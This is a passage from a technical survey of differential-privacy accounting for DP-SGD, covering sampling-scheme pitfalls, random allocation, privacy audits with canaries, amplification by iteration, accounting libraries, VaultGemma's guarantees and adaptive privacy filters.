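An accountant can also be wrong even when batches are sampled as it assumes. Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024) found in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* that some accountants assume the worst pair of datasets for one step is also the worst for many steps.

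The counterexample is a version of the coin-flip survey. The mechanism reports whether the sampled data contain a 1, and its answer is correct with probability 3/4. One dataset contains only zeros, and the other has one extra record with value 1, which is sampled with probability q = 1/2. The mechanism outputs 0 with probability 3/4 on the first dataset and 1/2 on the second. The table shows the smallest valid δ in each direction.

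| | One step, e^ε = 4/3 | Two steps, e^ε = 4/3 | Two steps, e^ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the record | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| Adding the record | 0.083 | 0.229 | 0.063 |

After one step, removing a record is worse than adding one at every ε. After two steps, removal is still worse at e^ε = 2, but adding the record is worse at e^ε = 4/3. An accountant that considered only removal would give δ = 0.167 at e^ε = 4/3, when the true value is 0.229.

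Zhu and colleagues recommend checking both directions, which avoids the error, and Google's accounting library does this. Lebeda and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that removal is always worse for Gaussian noise with Poisson sampling. They found no counterexample in a search over a wide range of settings.

### Confusing one kind of adjacency with another

Fixed-size batches cause a further problem under add-or-remove adjacency. Suppose each step draws exactly b of the n records, independently of the other steps. If the added record enters a batch, it takes another record's place, so the sum can change by 2C instead of C. Lebeda and colleagues prove that this scheme needs exactly twice the noise of Poisson sampling for the same guarantee.

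In the running example, fixed-size batches at σ = 4 therefore give the same ε as Poisson batches at σ = 2, about 2.2, compared with 0.95 for Poisson batches at σ = 4. The difference is much larger with less noise. For q = 0.001, σ = 0.8, 10,000 steps and δ = 10^-6, ε is 0.96 with Poisson sampling and 15.26 with fixed-size batches. Raising δ to 10^-4 only lowers the fixed-size ε to 10.62.

Under replace adjacency, Koskela and colleagues claimed that their pair of mixtures, with shifted parts at +1 and −1, covered both Poisson and fixed-size batches. Lebeda and colleagues proved that this pair is the correct worst case for Poisson sampling but not for fixed-size batches. For fixed-size batches, they built an accountant that computes a valid upper bound on δ from a dominating pair, and found that it did not generally beat a Rényi accountant. Bok later examined this reversal in detail.

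Lebeda and colleagues advise practitioners to match the accountant to the sampling scheme in their code, and to disclose the difference if they cannot.

### Truncated Poisson batches

One way to draw batches as the accountant assumes is to make Poisson sampling practical. Chua and colleagues set a maximum batch size B. If a Poisson batch is larger than B, the program keeps a random selection of B records. If it is smaller, the program fills the remaining places with dummy examples of zero weight. Every batch has the same shape.

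The truncated run is identical to an ordinary Poisson run unless some batch exceeds B. If a single batch exceeds B with probability Ψ, truncation raises δ by at most

T · (1 + e^ε) · Ψ.

In the running example, with 35,000 records, the average batch is 350 and its standard deviation is about 19. Capping the batch at 505 adds less than 10^-10 to δ, which is negligible next to 10^-5. However, every step then processes 505 places instead of 350, which adds 44% to the computation. The overhead shrinks for larger batches, because their size varies less relative to the average.

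For datasets too large for memory, Chua and colleagues generate the batches in parallel before training. For each record, they independently sample the list of steps it will join, then use a distributed system to group the records by step.

They tested the method on a dataset of about 46 million online advertisements, training models to predict clicks with ε = 5 and δ = 2.7 × 10^-8. At the same noise level, truncated Poisson and shuffled batches gave similar accuracy. Shuffling did worse once they raised its noise to the minimum their lower bound allows. Since that bound is optimistic for shuffling, correct accounting could only widen the difference. At very large ε, shuffling did slightly better.

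With Poisson sampling, about 37% of examples never appear in a one-epoch run, and about 0.7% never appear in five epochs. This reduced accuracy in the non-private runs but had no noticeable effect in the private runs.

### Random allocation

Random allocation uses every record a fixed number of times and is much easier to analyze than shuffling. In each epoch, it independently assigns every record to one of the M steps at random. This is called balls-and-bins sampling, with records as balls and steps as bins. A more general version assigns each record to k random steps out of the whole run.

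Unlike in shuffling, each record's batch is drawn independently of the other records. When a record is absent, no other record takes its place and no batch has a gap, so the other records' batches reveal nothing about where it would have been. Batch sizes still vary, by exactly as much as under Poisson sampling with q = 1/M, so accelerators still need padding.

*Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) describes the worst case for random allocation, which Chua and colleagues and, more generally, Shenfeld and Feldman established in 2025. Without the record, an epoch gives the attacker M independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With the record, one randomly chosen draw has its mean raised by 1/σ. This pair of distributions dominates the real updates even when each gradient depends on earlier ones. *Trade-off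 Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) gives a counterexample showing that the same reduction fails for shuffling.

### Adding ratios instead of logarithms

Random allocation needs a new kind of accountant because the steps of an epoch are no longer independent. If a record was in the batch at step 1, it cannot be in the batch at step 2.

Suppose an epoch has two steps. The first step's output is 3 times as probable with the record in the batch as without it, and the second step's output is half as probable. If the record were in both steps, the combined likelihood ratio would be the product, 1.5. With random allocation, the record is in exactly one of the two, each with probability ½, so the ratio is the average, 1.75.

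Composition multiplies likelihood ratios, so their logarithms, the privacy losses, add. Random allocation instead averages M of these ratios, so an accountant for one epoch needs the distribution of a sum of M ratios, each of the form e^(X/σ − 1/(2σ²)), where X is standard normal.

The Fourier transform is efficient only on an evenly spaced grid, but likelihood ratios vary widely. At σ = 0.5, values of X between −6 and 6 give ratios from about 0.0000008 to 22,000. An evenly spaced grid that represents the smallest ratios to within 1% would need more than two trillion points. Spacing the points evenly in the logarithm needs only about 2,400, but the sum of two points usually falls between grid points. The program must then add every pair separately, so halving the spacing quadruples the work.

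Feldman and Shenfeld published an accountant of this pairwise kind earlier in 2026. Ertan and van Dijk report that one run of it took between 6.5 minutes and 7.1 hours on one processor core for their training setups, and finding the right noise level takes several runs.

Feldman and Shenfeld (2026), in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, made the calculation much faster.

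1. Divide the ratios into bands, each running from one power of two to the next, and put m evenly spaced points in every band. The spacing doubles from one band to the next.
2. To add two ratios from the same band, use the ordinary Fourier method, which works because the points within a band are evenly spaced.
3. To add ratios from different bands, first round the smaller one to the spacing of the larger one's band. Every grid point from that band upward is a multiple of this spacing, so the final result is the same as rounding the exact sum.
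4. Combine the steps by doubling. The distribution for one step gives the distribution for two, then four, then eight.

An epoch of 1,000 steps needs about ten rounds of doubling, and the error grows with the number of rounds rather than the number of steps. Feldman and Shenfeld round using the mean-preserving method of Doroshenko and colleagues.

The running time is nearly proportional to the number of grid points instead of to its square. The main test was a distributed training scheme called PREAMBLE, in which random allocation limits how much data each user sends. The old accountant typically needed more than an hour for an accurate answer. The new one computes the loss distribution for one allocation in 0.012 seconds and lowers the bound on ε from 0.985 to 0.92 at the same noise level.

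Feldman and Shenfeld also report, citing their earlier paper, that random allocation is slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings when both use the same noise and average batch size.

### Closed-form bounds

For planning a training run, a formula can be more convenient than a program. Ertan and van Dijk prove that after E epochs of M steps, no attacker who starts with a 50% chance of being right can guess whether a record was in the data with accuracy above

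½ + ¼ · √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1).

For the running example, this gives 56.5%. Solving the formula for σ gives about 15% to 25% more noise than an exact calculation in the paper's main experiments.

They also prove that when E and M are both large, the whole run approaches a μ-Gaussian guarantee with μ = √((E/M)(e^(1/σ²) − 1)). In the running example E/M = 1, so μ is 0.254, the same as for Poisson sampling. So at σ = 4, the choice between the two schemes barely changes ε.

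van Dijk and Ertan give a closed-form bound on the attacker's whole trade-off curve for one epoch, which is valid only if σ is at least √(3/ln M). They call the bound tight, but this means only up to a constant factor. For σ = 1, it needs about 1.14 million steps to keep the curve within 0.01 of random guessing. Their own numerical approximation of the exact curve implies that about 2,700 steps are enough.

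*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* proves that very low noise cannot give meaningful privacy, and the result also covers random allocation. The threshold is σ = 1/√(2 ln M), where M is the number of steps in an epoch, or 0.23 for 10,000 steps. Below it, a worst-case attacker can guess whether an example was in the training data with about 73% accuracy after one epoch.

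### Which sampling scheme needs the least noise?

Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, compare all schemes in which the pattern of participation is drawn independently for each record, with an average of k uses in T steps. They show that using each record exactly k times, in steps chosen uniformly at random, is best when the noise is either very low or very high.

With low noise, the attacker can almost see which steps contained the record. If the record took part in n steps, the largest part of the privacy loss is n/(2σ²). In the running example, Poisson sampling uses a record 100 times on average, but it uses about one record in 100,000 more than about 145 times. These records determine ε at small δ, and using every record the same number of times removes them. Among schemes with a fixed count, choosing the steps as randomly as possible is best, so choosing a record's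 k steps at random from the whole run is better than using it once per epoch. This improvement is smaller than the one from fixing the count.

When the noise is high, the privacy loss depends mainly on the average rate at which steps use the record. This rate is the same for Poisson sampling and random allocation, so their ε values converge.

Dong and Özgür tested more than 60 training configurations from earlier studies. The table shows the noise multiplier needed in five of them, at δ between 8 × 10^-6 and 1.25 × 10^-5.

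| Target ε | Steps T | Uses per record k | Poisson, exact accountant | Allocation, Rényi accountant | Allocation, Feldman and Shenfeld | Allocation, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 176 | 3 | 0.560 | 0.588 | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| 8 | 1,953 | 50 | 0.961 | 1.15 | 0.933 | 0.924 |
| 3 | 195 | 10 | 1.30 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 6,250 | 10 | 0.609 | 0.874 | 0.597 | 0.596 |
| 1.26 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.22 | 2.09 | 1.19 | 1.18 |

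The largest noise reduction from random allocation, relative to Poisson sampling, is 9.6%, in the first row. With a Rényi accountant, the reduction disappears. In the last row, the noise calculated this way is 71% higher than for Poisson sampling, even though random allocation actually needs slightly less. Feldman and Shenfeld attribute the looseness of the Rényi bounds for random allocation partly to the conversion to ε and δ, and partly to formulas that cover only orders of 2 and above.

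The Feldman and Shenfeld accountant treats k uses in T steps as k separate rounds with one use each, which also loses a little accuracy. The Monte Carlo accountant of Dong and Özgür avoids this by simulating the attacker's view many times and averaging. For each simulated output, it has to average over every possible choice of k steps out of T. A recursion that goes through the steps one at a time and tracks how many uses remain computes this average in about T·k operations. The accountant first uses a quick upper bound on the loss to discard the vast majority of the simulated outputs, which add nothing to δ because their loss is below ε.

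A simulated average has random error, so it does not guarantee privacy by itself. The table's values come from a certified version, which adds the probability of a wrong answer to δ. The method gives δ only at a chosen ε, not the whole loss distribution, so its result cannot be used in a larger calculation that combines the run with other releases.

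## Does an exact epsilon equal what an attacker can learn?

Even when the training code samples batches exactly as the accountant assumes, ε is only an upper limit on what an attacker can learn. It is calculated for the most revealing run possible with a given sampling rate, noise level and number of steps. An attacker who targets an ordinary model may learn much less, especially if they see only the finished model.

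### Two meanings of "tight"

An exact accountant gives the smallest ε that holds for every run with the same settings. In the running example, an attacker can reach ε = 0.95 if they see all 10,000 noisy updates and the two datasets are the worst-case pair.

A guarantee can also be tight for one particular model and dataset, which is a much stronger property. Real gradients are often shorter than the clipping norm. The attacker does not know which other records are in each batch, so those records' gradients act as extra noise. The accountant's epsilon does not reflect either effect, because the accountant never uses the data.

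Researchers measure what a particular training run leaks by attacking it. A successful attack gives a lower bound on ε. If this is close to the accountant's upper bound, better accounting cannot lower ε much for that kind of run. If the two bounds are far apart, either the attack is weak or the run leaks less than the upper bound allows.

### How an audit works

An audit is a guessing game that the auditor plays many times.

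1. Choose a dataset and one extra record, called a *canary*.
2. Train many models, some with the canary and some without it.
3. Score each model, for instance by its error on the canary, and guess "present" if the score passes a threshold.
4. Count the mistakes. Let a be the fraction of models without the canary that the attacker flags as present, and b the fraction of models with it that the attacker misses.
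5. Differential privacy requires 1 − b ≤ e^ε · a + δ, and the same with a and b exchanged. So ε is at least ln((1 − b − δ)/a), and also at least ln((1 − a − δ)/b).

Since a and b come from a limited number of trials, the auditor replaces them with upper confidence limits. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an accounted ε of 4. Their weakest attacker picked a random record and checked only the final model's error on it. Over 1,000 trials, it correctly flagged 1.7% of the models that had used the record and wrongly flagged 0.2% of those that had not. Used directly, these rates give ε ≥ 2.1, but with the confidence limits the lower bound is only 0.31. Even an attacker who makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials could have a true error rate of 0.37%, so an audit with that many trials cannot give a bound above 5.60.

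Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker more power in stages. A record crafted to be easy to detect worked better than a random one, and access to every intermediate model helped only slightly more. On a dataset of shopping records with an accounted ε of 2, crafting a new record at every step raised the lower bound on ε from 0.25 to 0.37. Inserting a chosen gradient directly, without a record, raised the bound further.

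The strongest attacker chose the whole dataset, using random inputs labeled with the untrained model's own outputs so that their gradients were zero. The attacker also set the learning rate to zero so that noise from one step could not create gradients in the next. The lower bound on ε then reached 3.6, compared with an accounted ε of 4. The privacy guarantee has to cover this run even though the run does not train the model.

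Nasr and colleagues concluded that better accounting could not lower ε further without new assumptions about the attacker. Their evidence supports this only to within about 10%. A Rényi accountant overstates ε by roughly that much in a long run, so their audit was too coarse to distinguish it from an exact accountant.

### Audits with two training runs

Estimating ε directly requires many trials because, at δ = 10^-5, the outputs that determine ε are very rare. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues solved this in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) by using the known shape of Gaussian noise.

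Consider a Gaussian release with ε = 1 at δ = 10^-5, for which μ is 0.27. The best possible attacker who wrongly flags 23% of absent records catches about 32% of present ones. The formula in step 5 turns these rates into ε ≥ 0.33, even with unlimited trials. But the auditor can instead compute

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − Φ⁻¹(b) = 0.27

and convert it to ε = 1. In a test of the two methods, estimating μ gave a tight bound from 1,000 observations, while the direct method needed 100 million.

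The 2023 audit also collects observations at every training step. The auditor computes the usual noisy gradient sum and a second one that includes a canary gradient, which is a vector with a single nonzero coordinate of size C. The score for each sum is its component along the canary gradient. After rescaling, the scores are normal with standard deviation σ and have mean 0 without the canary and 1 with it, so two training runs supply thousands of observations. The auditor uses them to estimate the privacy of one step, then calculates the privacy of the whole run with an exact accountant.

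The table shows the lower bounds for one CIFAR-10 model when the attacker sees every update and chooses the canary gradient. The last two columns use the exact trade-off between the attacker's two error rates.

| Accounted ε | Direct method | Trade-off method, standard interval | Trade-off method, Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
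| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

The accounted ε is therefore nearly tight even for an ordinary dataset, if the attacker has this much access. Participants in federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model, can have such access. The bounds are slightly optimistic because the auditors chose the guessing threshold using the same data from which they computed the bounds, a common practice that they acknowledge is technically invalid.

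Audits can also find bugs. Nasr and colleagues planted errors in code with a claimed ε of 1.27. When the code clipped gradients after averaging them, the audit proved that ε was above 35. When the code added too little noise, the audit caught the error at a true ε of 1.57, while earlier methods missed it even at 2.17. However, an audit of single steps would probably miss an error in the sampling, such as using shuffled batches instead of Poisson sampling.

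### Attackers who see only the final model

Lower bounds fall sharply when the attacker can only plant an example and inspect the finished model. The 2023 audit found a lower bound of about 1.6 on CIFAR-10 at an accounted ε of 8, using 1,000 models trained with the planted image and 1,000 without it. It found no measurable leakage on images with random pixels and labels.

Better attacks have narrowed this gap. An accountant's guarantee holds for any starting parameters, so Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, chose starting parameters that make the canary easier to detect. At an accounted ε of 10, they obtained lower bounds on ε of 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 training records, the bounds rose to 7.21 and 6.95.

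How much an attacker can learn also depends on the type of model. In October 2026, Ertan and van Dijk reported that the best possible attack on a linear model came close to the theoretical limit for random allocation, while their attacks on ResNet-18, a much larger image network, did little better than guessing. Researchers are also still studying how much computation audits need. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) and *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) study audits that need a single training run.

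### Privacy amplification by iteration

A low audit result does not prove that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy, because a better attack may exist. Proving it requires an upper bound on the privacy loss from releasing only the final model. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) gives such a bound for *contractive* updates, which never move two sets of parameters further apart.

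A gradient step is contractive if the loss is *convex* and *smooth* and the learning rate is small enough. Convex means that a straight line between any two points on the loss's graph never dips below the graph. Smooth means that the gradient changes by at most some constant M times the distance moved. The learning rate can then be at most 2/M.

Suppose that two runs start a distance d apart and then take the same T contractive steps, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation v. Feldman and colleagues prove that the Rényi divergence between their final parameters is at most

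αd² / (2Tv²).

The noise from every step helps to hide the initial difference. In the worst case, the steps change the parameters only by adding noise. The total noise then has variance Tv², and the bound is the usual formula for one Gaussian release.

Suppose training makes one pass over n records, using one record per step. After the step that uses the protected record, the runs with and without it take identical steps, so later noise hides the difference. The Rényi bound for the first record is 1/n of the bound for the last. Unlike in amplification by sampling, the order of the records doesn't have to be random or secret. But the last record gets no extra protection, so the guarantee for the whole dataset doesn't improve without a further change, such as using public data for the final steps.

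### Why Rényi divergence suits the proof

The proof uses a *shifted* Rényi divergence. For a shift z, this is the smallest Rényi divergence you can get by moving each outcome of one distribution by at most z. It follows two rules.

- Applying the same contractive map to both distributions does not increase the shifted divergence.
- Adding Gaussian noise to both allows us to reduce the shift by any amount s, at a cost of αs²/(2v²).

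The shifted divergence with z = d is zero at the start, because moving one starting point by d makes the two runs identical. We then reduce the shift by d/T at each step until it reaches zero. This adds at most T · α(d/T)²/(2v²) to the divergence, which is the bound above. Equal reductions give the smallest total because the amount added at each step grows with the square of the reduction s.

Rényi divergence makes this easy because, at a fixed order, each step's contribution has a simple formula and the contributions add up. *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (2024) gives a similar argument with trade-off functions. With random batches, however, finding the best sequence of shifts is intractable, so the paper uses a reasonable sequence instead.

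### Bounds that stop growing

For many passes over the data, the bound of Feldman and colleagues still grows without limit. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed this growth for convex, smooth losses by also confining the parameters to a region of diameter D. After each step, the algorithm moves any parameters that have left the region back to its nearest point. If C is the largest possible gradient length and η the learning rate, the Rényi bound is, up to a constant factor,

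R(α) ≈ α · (q²/σ²) · min(T, T*), where T* = Dn/(ηC).

After T* steps, further training does not increase the privacy loss. The formula has a matching lower bound, so it is correct up to a constant for a wide range of settings.

1. Look at the two runs T* steps before the end. However long they have been training, they are at most D apart.
2. Use part of the noise in the remaining steps to hide the difference between the datasets. This costs an amount proportional to T*, as in ordinary accounting.
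3. Use the rest of the noise to hide the distance D. By amplification by iteration, this costs an amount proportional to 1/T*.

The two privacy losses are equal at T* = Dn/(ηC). In the running example, n is 35,000. If the region's width D is ten times the longest possible gradient step, ηC, then T* is about 350,000 steps, ignoring constants. The run stops after 10,000 steps, so this theorem would not lower its ε.

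For *strongly convex* losses, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount m everywhere, the threshold is much lower, about 1/(ηm) up to a logarithmic factor. According to *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024), a 2024 paper by Altschuler, Bok and Talwar improved the analysis for these losses and removed the need for a bounded region.

### Losses that are not convex

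Neural network losses are not convex. They have many valleys, and two nearby points on either side of a ridge can move apart, so Altschuler and Talwar thought convexity was probably essential to their approach.

Chien and Li showed that a bound can level off without convexity. If the loss is smooth but not convex, a gradient step can increase distances by a factor of at most 1 + ηM. The shift can therefore grow at every step, which makes later noise less useful. With ηM = 0.1, all the later noise together counts for less than five steps of noise, however long the run lasts. In the convex case every step counts fully, so the nonconvex bound levels off later and at a higher value.

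They also relax smoothness to a weaker condition, in which the gradient changes by at most a constant times the distance raised to some power between 0 and 1. They do not claim that neural networks satisfy this condition in general, and their analysis still requires a bounded region without strong convexity.

Asoodeh and Diaz had already proved in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) that the privacy loss levels off when gradients are clipped and the parameters stay in a bounded region, without assuming that the training loss is convex or smooth. Their proof uses the hockey-stick divergence, so Rényi divergence is convenient for these proofs but not necessary.

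### Does hiding the intermediate models help neural networks?

Releasing only the final model does not, in general, improve the privacy guarantee for non-convex losses. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a loss that stores the whole history of training in the final model. At each step, its gradient computes the privacy loss from the latest noisy value in the parameter and adds it to a running total in the parameter's higher digits, which the noise does not affect. Clipping limits what one gradient can store, so the construction spreads the total over a huge dataset, 10 billion records in the test. Audits of the final model matched the accounted ε at 1, 2, 4 and 10, though without confidence intervals. Ertan and van Dijk similarly prove that, under random allocation, the final model reveals exactly as much as the worst-case pair for some model, loss and optimizer.

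These constructions are artificial, but Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, 2024) found the same result with ordinary image classifiers when the attacker's gradient enters every step. The attacker puts the gradient's full length C into one coordinate and compares that coordinate's value before and after training. Over T steps, the signal adds up to TC and the noise to √T · σC. This gives μ = √T/σ, the same as if the attacker had seen all T updates. The gradients of real examples hardly interfere because they are spread over so many parameters.

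When the attacker's gradient entered only every fifth or twenty-fifth step, the ε measured by the audit fell short of the accounted ε. To test whether a stronger attack could reach it, Cebere and colleagues designed a loss in which a gradient planted once, at the start, influences the direction of all later gradients. When the batch was large relative to the noise, hiding the intermediate models gave no protection. With small batches, hiding them reduced the leakage, but the leakage leveled off above zero, whereas for convex losses it fades away. The running example, with batches of about 350 and σ = 4, appears to fall in the large-batch case.

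Neither paper settles what happens with the losses people use in practice. Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that one record in a common architecture could steer the gradients of all the others as strongly as it does under the loss they designed. If so, hiding the intermediate models may offer some protection, but nobody has proved a bound that a practitioner could use for an ordinary neural network, so someone who publishes only the final weights must still report the ε for releasing every update.

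## Where is Rényi accounting still used?

For an ordinary DP-SGD run with settings fixed in advance, the main software libraries now use or recommend exact accountants. Rényi accounting remains the simplest tool, and sometimes the only practical one, when the settings change during training, when the released model is the best of several, or when an accountant cannot separate the privacy losses of individual steps.

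### What the libraries offer

Opacus, a library for PyTorch, originally tracked privacy loss with a Rényi accountant. The default is now the PRV accountant of Gopi and colleagues, according to the *Privacy Engine* documentation, but users can still choose a Rényi accountant or one based on Gaussian differential privacy. Opacus also forms batches by Poisson sampling unless the user turns this off.

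Google's dp-accounting library has no default accountant, so users choose one each time, even when they only want its *Mechanism Calibration* function to find a noise level. The library's *Privacy Accountant* documentation describes the exact accountant as generally tight but possibly slow, and the Rényi accountant as faster but not tight in general.

JAX Privacy uses dp-accounting and recommends the exact accountant because it allows less noise and is still reasonably fast. In an example from JAX Privacy's *jax_privacy.accounting*, a run with q = 0.1, σ = 3 and 512 steps has ε = 3.77 at δ = 10^-6. A Rényi accountant with the sharper conversion rule gives about 4.05, or 7% more. The library's interface for Keras, a neural network toolkit, also calibrates noise with the exact accountant, but DeepMind's *Source code for jax_privacy.keras_api* leaves Poisson sampling off by default. Users have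 to turn it on or supply Poisson batches themselves for the calculated ε to apply.

Some other software still depends on Rényi accounting. NVIDIA's Safe Synthesizer tool falls back on it when the PRV accountant fails to converge. Flower, a framework for federated learning, has an *RdpAccountant* that wraps Google's library.

Google's two accountants cover different sets of procedures, as the table shows. The entries come from TensorFlow's published Rényi code and Google's *Source code for dp_accounting.pld.pld_privacy_accountant*.

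| Procedure | Rényi accountant | Exact accountant |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD with Poisson batches | Yes | Yes |
| DP-SGD with truncated Poisson batches | No | Yes |
| Fixed-size batches, replace adjacency | Yes | No |
| Best of a random number of runs | Yes | No |
| Exponential mechanism | Specific formula | Generic worst case |

For fixed-size batches, the Rényi code uses the formula of Wang and colleagues, not Bok's newer one, which can double ε. The code defines the noise multiplier relative to the sensitivity, which is 2C under replace adjacency, so σ = 3 must be entered as 1.5.

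In the last row, the Rényi accountant gives a much smaller ε than the exact one. The exponential mechanism picks one option from a list, with a probability that rises exponentially with the option's score. Its privacy losses always lie in an interval of width ε, whereas a general ε-private procedure can have losses anywhere from −ε to ε. According to dp-accounting's *DpEvent* documentation, only the Rényi accountant uses this fact. For 400 selections with ε = 0.1 each, the Rényi accountant gives a total ε of about 4.7 at δ = 10^-5, and the exact accountant gives about 10. An exact accountant that used the narrower interval could close most of this gap.

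### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, entirely with DP-SGD. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 under zero-out adjacency. They used truncated Poisson batches and the exact accountant of Doroshenko and colleagues. The run had 100,000 steps, an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614.

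The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Each repeated sequence counts as a separate record. For text that appears in seven sequences, the general rule for groups of records gives only ε = 14 at δ ≈ 2 × 10^-5, which is very weak protection.

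The training data contain about 13 trillion tokens, or roughly n = 13 billion sequences, so δ is close to 1/n. This is about 14 times the value given by the 1/n^1.1 rule of Ponomareva and colleagues. Each sequence takes part in about four steps on average.

The choice of accountant matters a lot for this run because the noise is so low. A Rényi accountant would overestimate ε, giving a value above 3, because the run's total Rényi bound jumps from about 0.01 at order 7 to about 18 at order 8. The central limit formula would underestimate ε at about 0.3, which would seriously overstate the model's privacy.

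Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorization by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorization, while every non-private Gemma model they compared showed some. Private training also made the model much less accurate. VaultGemma correctly answered 52% of the grade-school science questions in ARC-E, compared with 71% for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size and 51% for the much older GPT-2.

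### Changing the noise during training

A trainer may want to lower the noise when progress stalls, or stop early and spend the remaining privacy budget elsewhere. The composition theorems behind exact accountants do not cover such choices. A *privacy filter* is a rule that tracks the settings chosen so far and refuses any step that would exceed the budget. Rogers and colleagues introduced filters in 2016, and Feldman and Zrnic showed in 2021 that Rényi differential privacy has a simple and tight filter (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, 2026).

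The Rényi filter fixes an order α and a budget B, and allows another step as long as the sum of the steps' RDP bounds stays at or below B. The whole run then has an RDP bound of B at order α.

1. The trainer chooses the settings of step t from earlier outputs, so the bound R_t is known before the step runs.
2. Given those outputs, the average of e^((α−1)L_t) is at most e^((α−1)R_t), where L_t is the step's privacy loss. The average of e^((α−1)(L_t − R_t)) is therefore at most 1.
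3. Multiplying these factors over all the steps gives a product whose average is also at most 1.
4. The sum of the R_t never exceeds B, so the average of e^((α−1)L) for the total loss L is at most e^((α−1)B). This is the definition of the RDP bound.

In the running example, the best order under the sharper rule is 17, and the budget at that order is 0.554. After 5,000 steps at σ = 4, half the budget is left. If the trainer then lowers σ to 3, the filter allows about 2,700 more steps, and ε is still 1.04 at the end.

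In February 2026, two papers independently showed that the obvious exact filter is invalid. That filter would combine the loss distributions of the steps chosen so far and stop when the result exceeds the budget.

For example, suppose the budget is ε = ln 3 and δ = 0.25. The first release is the coin-flip survey, which has a loss of ln 3 with probability 3/4 and −ln 3 with probability 1/4. There are two options for the second release.

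- Option A is another survey, which reports the true answer with probability 2/3.
- Option B reveals the true answer outright with probability 1/4 and otherwise outputs nothing.

After a first loss of ln 3, any positive loss in the second release pushes the total above ε. Option A then adds 1/3 to δ and option B adds 1/4. After a first loss of −ln 3, option A cannot push the total above ε and adds nothing, while option B still adds 1/4.

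Always choosing A gives δ = ¾ · ⅓ = 0.25, and always choosing B also gives 0.25, so the exact filter allows both. But if an analyst chooses A after a "yes" and B after a "no", a person whose true answer is yes has δ = ¾ · ⅓ + ¼ · ¼ = 0.3125. This exceeds the budget even though each path looks acceptable on its own. A Rényi filter would reject option B because its Rényi divergence is infinite.

Tran and colleagues show that the same failure occurs with sampled Gaussian releases, using an example with q = 0.5, so the Fourier-based accountants cannot simply be extended to adaptive settings. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies when the exact filter works for every budget. Apart from some degenerate cases, the condition is that of any two permitted releases or combinations of releases, one must be at least as revealing as the other at every pair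 of error rates. Gaussian releases without sampling meet this condition because a single number μ ranks them, but nearly all other realistic sets of releases do not.

Regehr and colleagues prove that if an exact filter enforces a budget of (ε, δ), the interaction still satisfies differential privacy, with both parameters multiplied by a factor that grows only polylogarithmically in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds. This bounds the privacy loss in theory, but it doesn't give a trainer a specific number to publish.

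μ-Gaussian differential privacy has a valid filter, which allows a new step as long as the sum of the μ² stays within budget. It doesn't help with DP-SGD, because the smallest valid μ for a sampled step is 1/σ whatever the sampling rate. The running example would reach μ = 25, the same as if every record were in every batch. Tran and colleagues also built an approximate filter from a central limit theorem. It is tighter than the Rényi filter when q is extremely close to 0 or 1, but underestimates the privacy loss at realistic sampling rates.

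Rényi filters are still the standard choice for adaptive DP-SGD. In LY Corp's library for private database queries, the Rényi accountant supports adaptive settings and the exact accountant does not.

### Giving each record its own budget

A record whose gradient is shorter than the clipping norm C loses less privacy than an ordinary accountant calculates. *Individual accounting* tracks each record's privacy loss separately, using the norm of its clipped gradient at every step.

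A gradient of length C/2 with σ = 4 has the same privacy loss as one of length C with σ = 8. In the running example, halving the gradient's length reduces the loss per step by a factor of about 4.1. A record whose gradients were always this short could take part in about 41,000 steps before using up the budget that other records use up in 10,000. When a record's budget runs out, the program drops it and continues training on the others.

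Riess and colleagues list Feldman and Zrnic's individual accounting among the techniques that rely entirely on Rényi differential privacy. It needs a filter because a record's gradient depends on the current parameters, which depend on all the earlier noisy updates, so the record's privacy loss at step 5,000 is unknown until training gets there. The individual totals depend on the private data, so the trainer can't publish them without further privacy loss.

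### Paying for a hyperparameter search

If a trainer runs a search with 100 copies of the running example, adding up the privacy losses of all the runs gives ε ≈ 15, even though the trainer releases only the best model.

No better bound is available if the number of runs is fixed. Suppose each run produces a poor model with probability 0.5, and one record raises this by a factor of e^0.1, to 0.553. A search that releases the best of 100 runs releases a poor model only if all 100 are poor, so the record raises the probability of releasing a poor model by a factor of e^10 ≈ 22,000.

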